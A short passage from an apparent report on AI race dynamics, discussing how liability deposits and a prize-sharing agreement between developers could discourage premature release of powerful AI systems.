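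This would considerably reduce the deposit required, although Tan's formula does not reflect it. If forfeiture were certain, the deposit would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, or $100 billion, because the developer would weigh the prize against a certain loss instead of a 10 per cent chance of one. Even that may be more than most companies could raise. A smaller deposit would still discourage some premature releases, but a developer that expected the winner to dominate the world might forfeit it and release early anyway. Tan therefore also proposes an agreement to share the prize. In this example, promising the loser about 45 per cent of the prize would delay the race as much as full liability would, without any deposit.
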